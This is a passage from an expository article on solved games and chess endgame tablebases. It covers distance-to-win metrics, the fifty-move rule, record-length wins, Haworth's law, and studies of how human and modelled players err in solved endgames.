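Positions can repeat in this game, unlike in Connect Four, so a program that stores only the value of each position might repeat moves forever without converting a won position into a win. Gévay and Danner therefore stored distances as well. The player to move wins 53.6% of the 27 billion positions, draws 22.3% and loses 24.1%. The longest win takes 206 plies.

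To grade the draws, they sorted positions into groups by the number of stones that each player had on the board and still had to place. Once all stones are on the board, the score of a group for one player is

(wins + ½ × draws) / all positions,

counting positions with either player to move. With six stones against three, the stronger side wins 40% of the positions where it is to move and draws the other 60%. Where the weaker side is to move, the stronger side wins 3% and draws 97%. The score is therefore (40 + 3 + ½ × 157) / 200, or about 0.61, where 0.5 would be even. Gévay and Danner ranked the groups by score and used a modified retrograde analysis to give each draw the rank of the group in which best play would end up. Their program then headed for the drawn positions with the highest rank.

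The program with graded draws won 25% to 57% of its games against an ordinary search program, and the version without grades won 12% to 21%. The results varied with the number of positions the search program examined per move, which ranged from 100,000 to 1.6 million. On a website where people play each other, the program with graded draws won 18 of 36 games against players rated as masters, while the version without grades won 11 of 47. The samples of games against people are small, but the version with graded draws did better in them too.

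Unlike the values, the grades are predictions about where opponents go wrong, and they can be poor predictions. Gévay and Danner lowered the rank of one group by hand because the program steered toward it too readily, and the program then won more games. A cruder grading that compared only the number of stones did better against three of the four strengths of computer opponent. The main method gave 64% of draws a neutral grade of zero.

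In a side experiment, Gévay and Danner tried choosing, among the sound moves, the one that left the opponent with the fewest optimal replies. This is close to aiming for positions with a high blunder potential, and they report that it had no significant effect on the results. They give no figures, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that counting the bad moves isn't a reliable way to find positions that are hard in practice.

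### Which solutions can be used to test a player

| Game | Kind of solution | Labelled positions | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, large boards | ultra-weak | 1 | no |
| Checkers | weak | 3.9 × 10¹³ of 5.0 × 10²⁰, nearly all with ten pieces or fewer | no |
| Othello, 8×8 | weak | about 1.5 × 10⁹ of 10²⁸ | no |
| Othello, 6×6 | semi-strong | 9.7 × 10⁷ | no, but exact winning margins in discs |
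| Connect Four | semi-strong | 3.4 × 10⁸ of 4.5 × 10¹² | no |
| Connect Four | strong | all 4.5 × 10¹² | by search |
| Nine men's morris | strong and ultra-strong | all 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | yes |
| Chess, up to seven pieces | strong for these endings | all 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | yes |

The number of positions in a game is a poor guide to how hard it is to play. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a game's size and the difficulty of choosing correct moves as separate dimensions. They rate checkers as moderate in size and high in difficulty, and Connect Four as low in both. They give numbers for size but only these verbal ratings for difficulty.

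Measuring how often a checkers player blunders over whole games requires a label for every position where the player moves, which the weak solution doesn't guarantee. If the player makes a mistake with 20 pieces on the board, the game continues from a position that perfect play would have avoided, and that position may have no label. Weaker players will tend to stray further from the lines that the solution covers, so an error rate based only on labeled moves could be badly biased.

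A researcher can avoid this problem by using a game with a strong solution, or one with a semi-strong solution and a matching perfect opponent. The test can also start inside an endgame database. The number of pieces never goes up, so a game that starts from a seven-piece chess position can't leave the tables, whatever mistakes the players make.

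## Measuring the distance to a forced win

A table of wins, draws and losses is enough to identify every blunder, but it doesn't give the length of a win. To measure that, a program has to count moves up to some event, and chess programmers use three conventions for which events end the count.

- DTM, depth to mate, ends only at checkmate.
- DTC, depth to conversion, ends at checkmate or at a capture or promotion that keeps the win.
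- DTZ, depth to zeroing, ends at checkmate or at a capture or any pawn move that keeps the win. The name refers to the counter for the fifty-move rule, which captures and pawn moves reset to zero.

Call a move final if it ends the count. The score s of a move is then

s = 1 if the move is final

s = 1 + the distance d of the resulting position if it is not

and the distance of a position follows as in retrograde analysis:

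won position: d = the smallest s among the moves that keep the win

lost position: d = the largest s among all legal moves

A player who is already checkmated has d = 0. The three metrics differ only in which moves count as final. The loser can also make a final move, for instance when forced to promote a pawn.

These formulas count plies, but chess players usually quote the winner's moves, which is half the number of plies, rounded up.

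A pawn ending from Haworth's collection of records illustrates all three metrics. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on g2, Black has a king on a5, and Black is to move. White can force a winning pawn move within 10 moves (DTZ), a promotion within 19 (DTC) and mate within 28 (DTM). If White could push the pawn on the first move and still win, the DTZ would be 1. The value of 10 means that an early push throws the win away, so White has to bring the king across the board first.

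### Why the three distances come in a fixed order

Every promotion is a pawn move, so each list of final moves includes everything on the list before it. Suppose White can force mate within n plies. The same play must produce a capture, a promotion or mate within n plies, because the mate itself counts, so DTC is at most n. The same argument applied to DTC and DTZ gives

DTZ ≤ DTC ≤ DTM.

DTZ and DTC are equal when there are no pawns, because only captures and mates can then end either count. They are also equal when the only pawns block each other, since no pawn can move until there is a capture.

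Different metrics can recommend different moves. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c1, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and White is to move.

| Metric | Best play | Distance | Mate on move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTC | queen takes rook, king to c8, queen to d2, king to b8, queen to d8 | 1 | 3 |
| DTM | queen to c7 with check, king to a8, queen to a7 | 2 | 2 |

Both moves win, so neither is a blunder. Taking the rook is best by DTC because the capture ends the count at once, while the check is best by DTM because it mates a move sooner. In the pawn ending above, a player following DTZ pushes the pawn on White's tenth move, as soon as pushing it keeps the win. Mate then takes 30 moves instead of 28.

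### The fifty-move rule and the move counter

None of these metrics accounts for the fifty-move rule, which allows a player to claim a draw after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move. *Depth to Mate and the 50-Move Rule* (Huntington and Haworth, 2015) traces the rule to Ruy López in 1561 and regards it as a practical rule for players rather than an intrinsic part of the game. FIDE, the international chess federation, at times allowed more moves in certain endings because analysis had shown that fifty were not enough to win. It withdrew these exceptions in 1992.

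A cursed win is a position that would be won without the fifty-move rule but is drawn with it. For the defender, the same position is a blessed loss. Tables that distinguish these from ordinary wins, draws and losses therefore have five possible results instead of three.

If DTZ is more than 100 plies, the win is cursed, because the defender can reach the limit of the 50-move rule before the next capture or pawn move. But a small DTZ doesn't guarantee a win. In one of Huntington and Haworth's examples, White has a king on b4, a bishop on h3 and a pawn on d7, and Black has a king on a1 and a knight on b8. White promotes to a knight on the first move, so the DTZ is one ply. The resulting ending, bishop and knight against knight, needs too many moves without a capture, so the game is a draw under the rule. Without the rule, White could force mate in 199 plies.

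Under the 50-move rule, the same arrangement of pieces can have several distances to mate, because fewer plies remain before a draw when the counter stands at 90 than when it stands at 0. DTM50, the version of DTM that respects the rule, therefore depends on both the position and the counter. A capture or pawn move resets the counter to 0, and any other move adds 1. If the counter reaches 100 without a mate, the game is drawn. Even a mate in two plies fails when the counter stands at 99, because the losing side's move brings it to 100.

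Galen Huntington computed the first tables that give this distance for every value of the counter. They cover endings with up to five pieces and a few with six. With at most four pieces and the counter at zero, the fifty-move rule changes nothing, because the longest win takes only 85 plies. In the five-piece ending KBBKN (two bishops against a knight), the rule turns 21% of the wins with White to move into draws, and 48% of those with Black to move. In KNNKP (two knights against a pawn), the figures are 26% and 47%.

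In some endings, the rule turns the longest wins into draws, so the longest remaining win is shorter than before. In others, the longest remaining win is longer, because the winner has to push a pawn or allow a capture earlier than would otherwise be best.

| Ending | Longest win without the rule, in plies | Longest win with the rule, counter at zero |
|---|---|---|
| KBBKN | 156 | 132 |
| KBNKN | 213 | 160 |
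| KPPKP | 254 | 282 |
| KQPKQ | 247 | 274 |

The counter can greatly change the distance to mate in a single position. In one KPPKP position, White has a king on c3 and pawns on e3 and e7, and Black has a king on a2 and a pawn on e2. White to move can normally mate in 17 plies. If the counter stands at 99, White must push or promote a pawn immediately to avoid the draw, and the win takes 275 plies. Huntington and Haworth also found a KNNKP position with 25 different distances to mate, depending on the counter.

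*Depth by the Rule* (Haworth, 2001) discusses DTR, the smallest k for which a position can be won under a k-move rule. DTR measures the effect of such rules without needing a counter, and it is never less than DTZ or more than DTM. In 2014, Haworth still described computing DTR tables as a challenge for the future.

### The longest known wins

Lewis Stiller's 1995 thesis included a six-piece KRNKNN position with a DTC of 243 moves. Nalimov's six-piece tables, completed in August 2005, give the longest mate as 262 moves, in the same ending. ChessBase (2022) also credits Stiller with the 262-move figure, but according to Haworth's timeline, Stiller's tables measured DTC, not distance to mate.

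The seven-piece record then rose quickly. Bourzutschky and Konoval found a DTC of 290 moves in October 2005 and one of 330 in March 2006. On 26 May 2006 they announced a win in KQNKRBN with a DTC of 517. Krabbé (2006) published the moves on the diary page *An ultimate Steel King*, along with Bourzutschky's comment that he doubted there were longer seven-piece wins. The DTM of this position later turned out to be 545. On 14 December 2012 a team using the Lomonosov supercomputer at Moscow State University reported the 549-move mate in KQPKRBN.

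The seven-piece Syzygy tables store a version of DTZ. Their longest entry is 1,034 plies, which matches the 517-move win. With pawns on the board, revoof reports that the longest wait before a winning pawn move is 656 plies. The 517-move figure is only the longest known seven-piece DTC value. Lichess describes a seven-piece DTC set as a possible future addition.

The longest eight-piece win that Bourzutschky has reported has a DTC of 584 moves. White has a king on c3, a rook on a8, bishops on c1 and e3 and a pawn on h2, and Black has a king on d1, a queen on h4 and a pawn on h3. Both bishops stand on dark squares, so one of them must be a promoted pawn. ChessBase presents the result as part of Bourzutschky's work on endings without pawns, but the position has a pair of blocked pawns. He and Konoval checked the result with two different programs, according to the game file posted in *How is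 work on 8-man tablebases progressing?* (Halbersma and syzygy, 2024).

The 584-move win was most likely discovered in the year between Bourzutschky's first report on eight-piece endings and a video announcing a new record. Chess for All Ages' *Eight-piece Tablebase in the Lab* (2022) dates the report to 21 April 2021 and the video to 25 April 2022. The game file is dated 7 May 2022. Some accounts date the discovery to 2021, the year of the report, but that is probably too early. The report, as quoted in Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases*, gives 400 moves as the longest win without pawns and suggests that wins may stop getting longer at about eight pieces. Bourzutschky would hardly have left out a 584-move win while making that argument.

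| Pieces | Longest DTM, in moves | Growth, in plies | Longest known DTC, in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 (KPK) | | 19 (KPK) |
| 4 | 43 (KPKR) | × 1.5 | 33 (KBNK) |
| 5 | 127 (KPPKP) | × 3.0 | 114 (KNNKP) |
| 6 | 262 (KRNKNN) | × 2.1 | 243 (KRRPKQ and KRNKNN) |
| 7 | 549 (KQPKRBN) | × 2.1 | 517 (KQNKRBN) |
| 8 | unknown, at least 584 | | 584 (KRBBPKQP) |

### Haworth's law

Haworth (2013), in *Haworth's Law*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the longest DTM for three to seven pieces. With k pieces on the board and the distance in plies, the result was

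log₁₀(longest DTM) ≈ 0.3373k + 0.6817.

Each extra piece therefore multiplies the longest win by 10^0.3373, or about 2.2, and three extra pieces multiply it by about ten. People often describe this as a doubling for every added piece. Haworth called it a prediction like Moore's law, not something that can be proved from the rules. It rests on five data points, and the individual steps in the growth column above range from 1.5 to 3.0.

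For eight pieces, the formula predicts a longest mate of about 2,400 plies, or 1,200 moves. Haworth estimated a 90% chance that there is a win of at least 1,000 moves. The longest win found so far is about half the predicted length, so the formula appears to fail at eight pieces.

Bourzutschky suggests that the board may be getting too crowded, since more pieces create more opportunities for captures, which bring the game into a smaller ending sooner. He leaves open whether the growth will resume at nine pieces. On the usual scale, a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3, all odd. Without pawns, the difference between the two sides' totals is therefore always even with eight pieces and always odd with seven or nine. In KQNKRBN, which has seven pieces, the totals are 12 and 11. An eight-piece ending without pawns can't have a margin of one, which may make it harder to find a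 win that is both certain and very slow.

The evidence against the law is still incomplete. Haworth's formula predicts DTM, whereas 584 is a DTC. DTM is never smaller than DTC, so the longest eight-piece mate takes at least 584 moves, but this position gives no upper limit. As a forum user pointed out in *8-piece endgame tablebases* (jp and Chessqueen, 2022), nobody knows the actual maximum.

The search of eight-piece endings is also incomplete. By 2021 Bourzutschky had generated about 15% of the endings without pawns. He was confident that these included the longest wins, because most of the others are too one-sided. De Man agreed in 2024 that most of the likely candidates without pawns had been covered, and said that the idea of doubling was "really based on nothing". But in a later thread, de Man, posting as syzygy, noted that all the tables in Bourzutschky's published statistics seem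 to have at least two identical pieces on one side, which makes them easier to compute. KQNKRBN, which holds the seven-piece DTC record, has no such pair, so the missing tables may include good candidates for a longer win. The results so far don't match the law's prediction, but refuting the law would require complete DTM tables.

### When the metrics disagree about what is longest

For each piece count from four to seven, the position with the longest DTM is not the one with the longest known DTC, when both are counted in plies. The two measures can rank positions very differently, as with the 549-move win. White's six moves leading to the promotion to a knight are forced, so White cannot convert sooner against this defence, and the DTC is at least six. It may be somewhat higher, because Black is delaying mate, not promotion. The position's DTC therefore appears to be about 500 moves shorter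 than that of the 545-move win, although its DTM is longer.

Another of Haworth's positions has exact table values for both metrics. White has a king on a3, a rook on c6 and a pawn on b7, against a king on d7 and knights on a5 and b4. White promotes to a knight with check on the first move, so the DTC is 1, but the DTM is 253. The longest win with a queen against a bare king, a mate that most club players know, has a DTC of 10, ten times that of this 253-move win. Anyone using DTC to measure difficulty would have to add the length of the endings that follow the conversion.

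DTM has the opposite problem. It counts preambles, such as the six moves before the promotion in the 549-move win, and the moves needed to finish off an opponent once the position is simple. DTC counts neither, but it treats all conversions alike. In the 584-move line, as Bourzutschky notes, the program would have Black lose the queen in N + 1 moves rather than a pawn in N moves.

The two metrics also differ on what counts as the best defence. In the KQNKRBN position with a DTC of 517 and a DTM of 545, Haworth's two lines of play are the same for the first 224 moves. If both sides play by DTC, the first capture comes on move 517 and mate can follow on move 525. If both play by DTM, the first capture comes on move 515 and mate on move 545. The DTC line therefore delays the capture by two moves, but Black can be mated 20 moves sooner.

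DTM gives the fastest mate. Lichess explains that DTC fits how players think, since they often aim for a simpler winning ending, and that DTZ adapted to the fifty-move rule reliably avoids a draw by that rule where possible. Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth argue in *Chess endgames* that DTM, the most widely used metric at the time, was not the most efficient or effective one for play. The rules of chess determine each of these numbers exactly but not which one to call the distance, so a study that ranks positions by distance has to choose one, and its choice can reverse the ranking.

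### Drawn positions have no distance

None of the three metrics assigns a distance to a drawn position, because neither player can force a win and so there is no final move to count towards. The op1 tables store DTC values for wins and a special marker where the side in question has no win. A position is a draw if both sides get the marker. The 1984 Karpov–Kasparov position therefore has no distance, even though only one move holds the draw, and neither does a position with two bare kings.

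Lost positions have a distance, although the player to move cannot blunder in them because every legal move loses. Draws that a single careless move would lose have no distance.

The distance to a forced win after a wrong move in a drawn position measures how long the opponent needs to exploit the mistake, which may have little to do with how hard the mistake was to avoid. Different mistakes in the same position can also have different distances, so giving the position a single grade would require another convention.

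The fifty-move rule makes this gap larger. In KBBKNN, two bishops against two knights, it turns 50% of the wins with White to move and 71% of those with Black to move into draws. These positions have a DTM but no DTM50, so they have a distance to a win only if the rule is ignored.

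## Human error rates in solved chess endgames

A tablebase gives the length of a win but does not show whether people find longer wins harder. Two large studies have investigated questions like this by comparing tablebase measures with the moves people played.

Anderson and colleagues took their positions from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games. They kept positions with at most six pieces in which the player could blunder, which excluded lost positions but included many drawn ones. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

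### A model with one number for skill

Suppose b of a position's n legal moves are blunders, so that its blunder potential is β = b/n. Real players do better than the random player who errs at this rate. The model used by Anderson and colleagues assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If each blunder has a weight of 1 and each sound move a weight of c, the blunders' share of the total weight is

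error rate = b / (c(n − b) + b) = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

With c = 1, this is the random player again. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. At β = 0.9, the amateurs' error rate is 0.9 / (15 − 12.6) = 37.5%, and the top players' rate is 0.9 / (100 − 89.1) = 8.3%.

| Blunder potential | Random player | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
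| 0.3 | 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 55.9% | 16.0% |

This is equivalent to the item response theory formula, with difficulty ln(β / (1 − β)) and ability ln c. But here the difficulty comes from a tablebase. Every position has at least one move that keeps the game value, so the difficulty stays finite even if every player fails. If the model were exactly right, blunder potential would be a scale of difficulty that is the same for all players, who would differ only in c.

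Anderson and colleagues claim only that the model captures the shape of the average curves. Many individual positions may still not fit it.

### The position, the rating and the clock

Chess ratings predict results well. A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% of the points. Yet a modest rise in blunder potential (β) affected the error rate more than a 600-point rating gap. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, every rating group blundered less at a given β than the best group did at a β 0.2 higher. Even players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at β = 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. A higher rating still reduced the error rate, by about the same proportion at every level of blunder potential.

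Anderson and colleagues studied the effect of time pressure using games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves. Blunders became much more common in the last ten seconds, but when players had more than ten seconds left, extra time made little difference. The longer journal version of the paper reports that players with ten seconds left blundered on about 5% to 7.5% of moves, depending on their rating. As the clock approached zero, the rate rose to about 11% in all rating groups.

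Players blundered more often on moves they thought about longer. With at least 20 seconds left, they blundered on 4% of almost instant moves and on more than 8% of moves that took over three seconds. This is probably because players slowed down when they noticed they were unsure, but not by enough to make up for the difficulty, rather than because thinking made their moves worse.

The team also trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered. Half of the examples were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

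| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential only | 73% |
| All measures of the position | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All of the above | 75% |

The additional measures of the position are based on how many of the opponent's replies, one ply later, would be blunders. When only one move was sound, players blundered more often if the mistake would be hard to punish, which makes sense because such a mistake is also harder to recognise. When only one move was a blunder, players made it less often if it would be hard to punish, and Anderson and colleagues don't explain why.

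720 people from chess forums looked at pairs of positions and guessed which one White had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, while the program was right 79% of the time, even though the people could see the board and the program relied almost entirely on blunder potential.

Ratings were weak predictors partly because of who was in the sample. A pool that mixed amateurs with top players would make rating more informative, since their fitted error rates at β = 0.9 differ by a factor of more than four. Ratings also predicted better within a single position. In the 25 positions with over 500 blunders each, predictions were 62% correct using rating alone, 54% using time alone, and 63% using both.

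### Positions where stronger players err more

Some positions occurred thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could plot the error rate in a single position against the players' ratings. The error rate fell as ratings rose in some examples, as one would expect in most of them, but it stayed flat in several others and rose in several. They call the positions where it rose skill-anomalous.

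Deliberate risk-taking can't explain these examples. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win could gain nothing. The stronger players weren't simply rushing either, because the pattern remained when the team kept only moves made with at least ten seconds on the clock and after more than 0.735 seconds of thought, the median for these positions.

The journal version suggests a parallel with child development. Children learning English often say "spoke" correctly at first, switch to "speaked" once they learn the past-tense rule, and later return to "spoke". A chess player might similarly learn a useful rule before learning its exceptions. If so, the best players should get these positions right again, but the data included too few very highly rated players to check. The team also didn't estimate how common these positions are.

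Even a few positions where stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones are a problem for a universal difficulty scale. Suppose weaker players blunder in position A 10% of the time and stronger players 15%, while in position B the rates are 12% and 8%. B is harder for the weaker players and A is harder for the stronger ones, so any single ranking is wrong for one group. A better formula for calculating difficulty from the tablebase would not fix this. The one-parameter model also fails here because it predicts that a higher c lowers the error rate in every position.

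Error rates can also depend on how the game reached a position. The team compared the two most common preceding moves for each frequent position. In more than 10% of these positions, the blunder rates differed by at least 5 percentage points, and in more than 1% they differed by at least 20. Some of these rates come from as few as 50 games, so chance must account for part of the differences. If the rest is real, the previous move may have drawn the player's attention to the wrong part of the board, or it may show that the player was already following a bad plan. A measure of difficulty calculated from the position alone would not include either effect.

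### Distance as a source of misjudgement

Unlike Anderson and colleagues, the economists Salant and Spenkuch included distance among their measures. In *Complexity and Satisficing* (2024; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026), they examined about 227 million choices by 237,000 experienced players on Lichess, again with at most six pieces on the board. Every position in their sample had at least one winning move and at least one that did not win, so a mistake always means giving up a win.

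The study used two measures of a move's complexity. Depth is the move's distance to mate (DTM), and width is the number of legal replies the opponent has. Both are rough substitutes for the number of positions that could follow, which is too large to count for billions of moves.

In this model, a player sees only a noisy estimate of each move's true value, and more complex moves have noisier estimates. The player considers the moves in random order and plays the first one whose estimate exceeds some threshold. If no move does, the player plays the last one considered.

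Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the threshold for accepting a move is 0.5, and the noise follows a bell curve. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a player who considers a winning move rejects it about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the player rejects a winning move 31% of the time, accepts a drawing move 31% of the time and accepts a losing move 7% of the time. Long wins therefore become easier to overlook, and bad moves with long consequences become easier to play by mistake.

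Players' choices on Lichess fit this account. When a winning move was one standard deviation deeper (about 18 plies), players were 13.9 percentage points less likely to choose it. This is not an error rate, because players who avoid one winning move may choose another. They may also avoid deep moves because they prefer to win quickly. To address this objection, Salant and Spenkuch compared winning moves of equal depth but different width. At equal depth, games tend to end sooner when the opponent has more replies, because there are more ways to defend badly. Players who prefer quick wins should therefore choose wide moves more often, but players in the data chose them less often.

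They also tested the idea that players compare several moves and pick the one that looks best. If players do this, making one winning move more complex should draw choices away from the other winning moves, because a noisier estimate is more likely to come out highest by chance. Instead, the other winning moves became more popular. The comparison model failed a standard statistical test for more than 80% of 61,337 players with at least a thousand decisions each.

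### How often players throw away a win

Players gave up the win on about 6% of moves, compared with about 25% if they had chosen moves at random. They went on to win 31% of games after making such a mistake and 74% after playing a move that kept the win.

The error rate rises with the distance to mate. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports a rate of about 3% when the quickest mate is at most 8 moves away and more than 20% when it is at least 31 moves away. The paper gives these distances as at most 15 and over 60 "moves", but a footnote explains that these are plies, or single turns by one player.

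The final version no longer states the two percentages, but it graphs the same relationship for the same number of choices. It describes depth as a number of moves and omits the footnote, but the depth percentiles it lists are all odd for winning moves and all even for losing moves, as they should be in plies. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022), a version between the two, confuses plies with moves and describes a win "in 19" as mate in nineteen moves, when it is mate in ten.

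### An experiment on judging moves

The games show which moves people chose, but not whether they misjudged them. Salant and Spenkuch therefore ran an experiment with 3,966 online chess players in April and May 2023, which they preregistered by publishing their main analysis plan in advance. Each player saw up to 25 endgame positions with one legal move highlighted and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether the move won, drew or lost. The three answers were equally likely, so guessing would be wrong two-thirds of the time. Correct answers earned tickets in a raffle for gift certificates.

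The players misjudged 31% of the winning and losing moves. Each additional ply of depth raised the error rate by 0.62 percentage points, or 9.0 points per standard deviation. Width mattered much less, at 2.0 points per standard deviation. The sample was meant to cover depths from 0 to 50 plies evenly. If the average depth was about 25 plies, the fitted error rate rises from roughly 15% at 0 plies to 47% at 50 plies, which is mate in about 25 moves.

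The overall error rate, including drawing moves, was 37%. Given the number of answers in each group, this implies that players got about 49% of the drawing moves wrong. Draws were therefore the hardest category to recognise, and they are also the only category without a depth value.

Salant and Spenkuch tested whether depth only seems to matter because long wins occur in unfamiliar endings. When they compared different moves in the same position, the effect of depth grew to 0.99 points per ply, and it was 1.07 when they compared moves by the same piece. This is good evidence that the type of ending doesn't explain the result. However, some of these comparisons are between a winning move and a losing one, which may differ in more than depth.

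Depth alone is still a weak predictor of individual answers, accounting for 3.8% of the variation between right and wrong ones. Yes-or-no outcomes always leave a lot of variation unexplained, but a predictor this weak is more useful for averages over many positions than for ranking two positions by difficulty.

### Distance and the mix of moves

The 2021 version separates the effect of distance from that of blunder potential, which could overlap if positions with long wins also tend to have few winning moves. Among positions with the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves, and therefore the same blunder potential, the frequency of mistakes hardly changed up to a distance of about 20 plies, or mate in ten, then rose steeply. Distance therefore predicts errors in longer wins that blunder potential does not predict.

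The mix of available moves also affects the mistake rate when the distance to the quickest mate stays the same. Salant and Spenkuch found that each additional winning move lowered the rate by 0.28 percentage points, while an additional losing move raised it by 0.25 points and an additional drawing move by 0.81. They also found that replacing a losing move with a drawing one raised the rate by 0.84 points, even though blunder potential stays the same because both moves are blunders. Players evidently reject a losing move more easily than a drawing one, as the noisy-estimate model predicts.

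The raw mistake rates show how closely the two studies agree. The values in the last column below come from applying the amateur formula from Anderson and colleagues to the midpoint of each range.

| Share of legal moves that win | Mistakes when few moves draw | Mistakes when nearly all the bad moves draw | Formula with c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | 16% | 33% | 56% |
| 20–30% | 9% | 14% | 17% |
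| 50–60% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 80–90% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The formula predicts error rates fairly closely for players on a different website, Lichess, but it predicts far too many mistakes where winning moves are rare. One reason may be that a single winning move is sometimes obvious, such as the only way to recapture a piece. Anderson and colleagues considered this possibility, but in their data, positions with one sound move became harder as the number of legal moves grew. The Lichess players were also more experienced, and the sample left out drawn positions, so the cause remains unclear.

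A position is harder when a larger share of its legal moves are bad, which reconciles the studies' seemingly different results on the number of moves. The 2022 version reports almost no relationship between the number of legal moves and mistakes once the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves are equal. But if only one move is sound, adding legal moves raises the share of bad ones, so mistakes can still increase with the number of moves.

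A longer distance to mate also raises the error rate more for untitled players than for titled ones. In comparable positions, the error rate of players with official titles such as grandmaster was 0.8 percentage points lower than that of other experienced players. Almost all of this difference came from positions in which the quickest mate was more than about 25 plies away. In shorter wins, the two groups did about equally well.

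### Fast games and short wins

In the Lichess data, the median player had 22 seconds left and spent about one second on a move, so some of the errors may come from hurried play rather than from limits on what the players could work out. Salant and Spenkuch repeated their analysis on about 6.5 million decisions from slower games and found the same general pattern. They also checked tournament games, where 16 of 20 estimates were statistically significant and in the same direction. The other four were too imprecise to be conclusive. The direction of the effects thus appears to hold in slower play, but the percentages from fast games may not.

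The positions are not a random sample of the tablebase either, because they arose only when both players' moves led to them and neither player had resigned. Easy wins may be underrepresented, since opponents often resign in them, and a player who has trouble finishing a won game contributes more decisions than one who mates quickly. Salant and Spenkuch gave every player equal weight, which prevents the most active players from dominating the averages but doesn't change which positions people reach. They also excluded each player's first thousand decisions in won endgames, so the results describe people with a lot of practice.

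Very long wins are rare in the data. In half of the Lichess positions, the quickest mate was at most 17 plies away, and in 95% it was at most 51 plies away, or mate in 26. Nearly 13 million positions were at least 50 plies from mate, which is more than enough to calculate an average, but the graphs of mistakes stop at 80 plies.

If the trend line from the experiment continued past 50 plies, it would reach the error rate of pure guessing at about 82 plies, or mate in 41. The line therefore has to flatten somewhere, and beyond that point a greater distance to mate would no longer predict more errors in judging a move. The 549-move win is 1,097 plies long, more than thirteen times the longest distance on the graphs.

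## Models of imperfect players built on perfect-play data

Records of human play contain few long wins, but a computer program can start from any position in a tablebase. If the program makes mistakes at a controlled rate, the number of moves it needs to win measures how hard the position is for that program, even if no person has ever faced it. *Reference fallible endgame play* (Haworth, 2003) defined a family of artificial players that can be used for this.

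### Haworth's reference players

Each reference player has a competence, c. For every legal move, it looks up the resulting position in the tablebase and gives the move a weight that depends only on that position's game value and distance. It then picks a move at random in proportion to the weights. It uses no other knowledge of chess, and each choice is independent of the previous ones. A move to a position that is won in d moves has the weight

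(d + κ)^(−c),

where κ is a small positive number that keeps the weight finite when d is 0. Haworth measured d as DTC, in the winner's moves.

When c = 0, every weight is 1 and the player picks legal moves at random. As c grows, shorter wins become more likely relative to longer ones. In the limit the player always takes the quickest win, which is a strict form of perfect play.

Suppose c is 20, κ is close to 0, and there are only two moves, one that wins in 10 and one that wins in 11. The first move's weight is (11/10)^20 ≈ 6.7 times the second's, so the player chooses it 6.7/7.7 ≈ 87% of the time. If the moves instead win in 30 and 31, the ratio is (31/30)^20 ≈ 1.9, and the player chooses the faster win about 66% of the time.

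| Choice between wins in | c = 0 | c = 5 | c = 20 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 moves | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 and 11 moves | 50% | 62% | 87% | 99% |
| 30 and 31 moves | 50% | 54% | 66% | 84% |

The player is also less likely to choose the best move when there are more alternatives. If one move leads to a win in 10 and ten others lead to a win in 11, the player with c = 20 chooses the best move 6.7/16.7 = 40% of the time.

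A draw gets the same weight as a win longer than any in the ending. The longest win in KQKR takes 31 moves, so the lowest possible setting treats a draw like a win in 32. At that setting the player would throw away long wins very easily, but the user can choose a larger number or exclude drawing and losing moves altogether. Haworth and the programmer Rafael Andrist excluded these moves in their experiments, so their players never give away a win but may take longer than necessary to complete it.

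### Difficulty as the expected number of moves

A player who never gives up a win gets there in the end, if only by luck, so its success rate is 100% in every won position. Haworth therefore looks at how many moves the player needs on average. He treats the game as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present one. The state here is the distance to the win. For each distance i, a program averages over all positions in the ending to find the probability m(i, j) that the distance will be j after the player's move and the opponent's reply. The expected number of moves L then satisfies

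L(0) = 0

L(i) = 1 + the sum over all j of m(i, j) × L(j).

There is one such equation for each distance, and a computer can solve them all together.

Take an invented ending in which no win is longer than two moves. At distance 1, the player wins at once 90% of the time and otherwise slips back to distance 2. At distance 2, the player gets to distance 1 half the time and otherwise stays put. The equations are

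L(1) = 1 + 0.1 × L(2)

L(2) = 1 + 0.5 × L(1) + 0.5 × L(2),

which give L(1) = 1.33 and L(2) = 3.33. A perfect player would need one and two moves.

Haworth and Andrist's *Model Endgame Analysis* compared this theory with simulated games. A reference player with c = 20 and κ = 1 played KQKR 2,000 times against a perfect defender, always from a distance of 31 and without the fifty-move rule. It needed an average of 95.6 moves (standard error 2.3) to capture the rook or give mate, while the theory predicts 97.2. The quickest game took 37 moves and the slowest 395. The theory also gives the player a 12.67% chance of winning within 50 moves, but in the simulation it took 55 moves for that share of the games to finish.

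Averaging over all positions at the same distance therefore makes the prediction only slightly less accurate. But the theory and the simulated games use the same formula for choosing moves, so their agreement is not evidence that people play this way.

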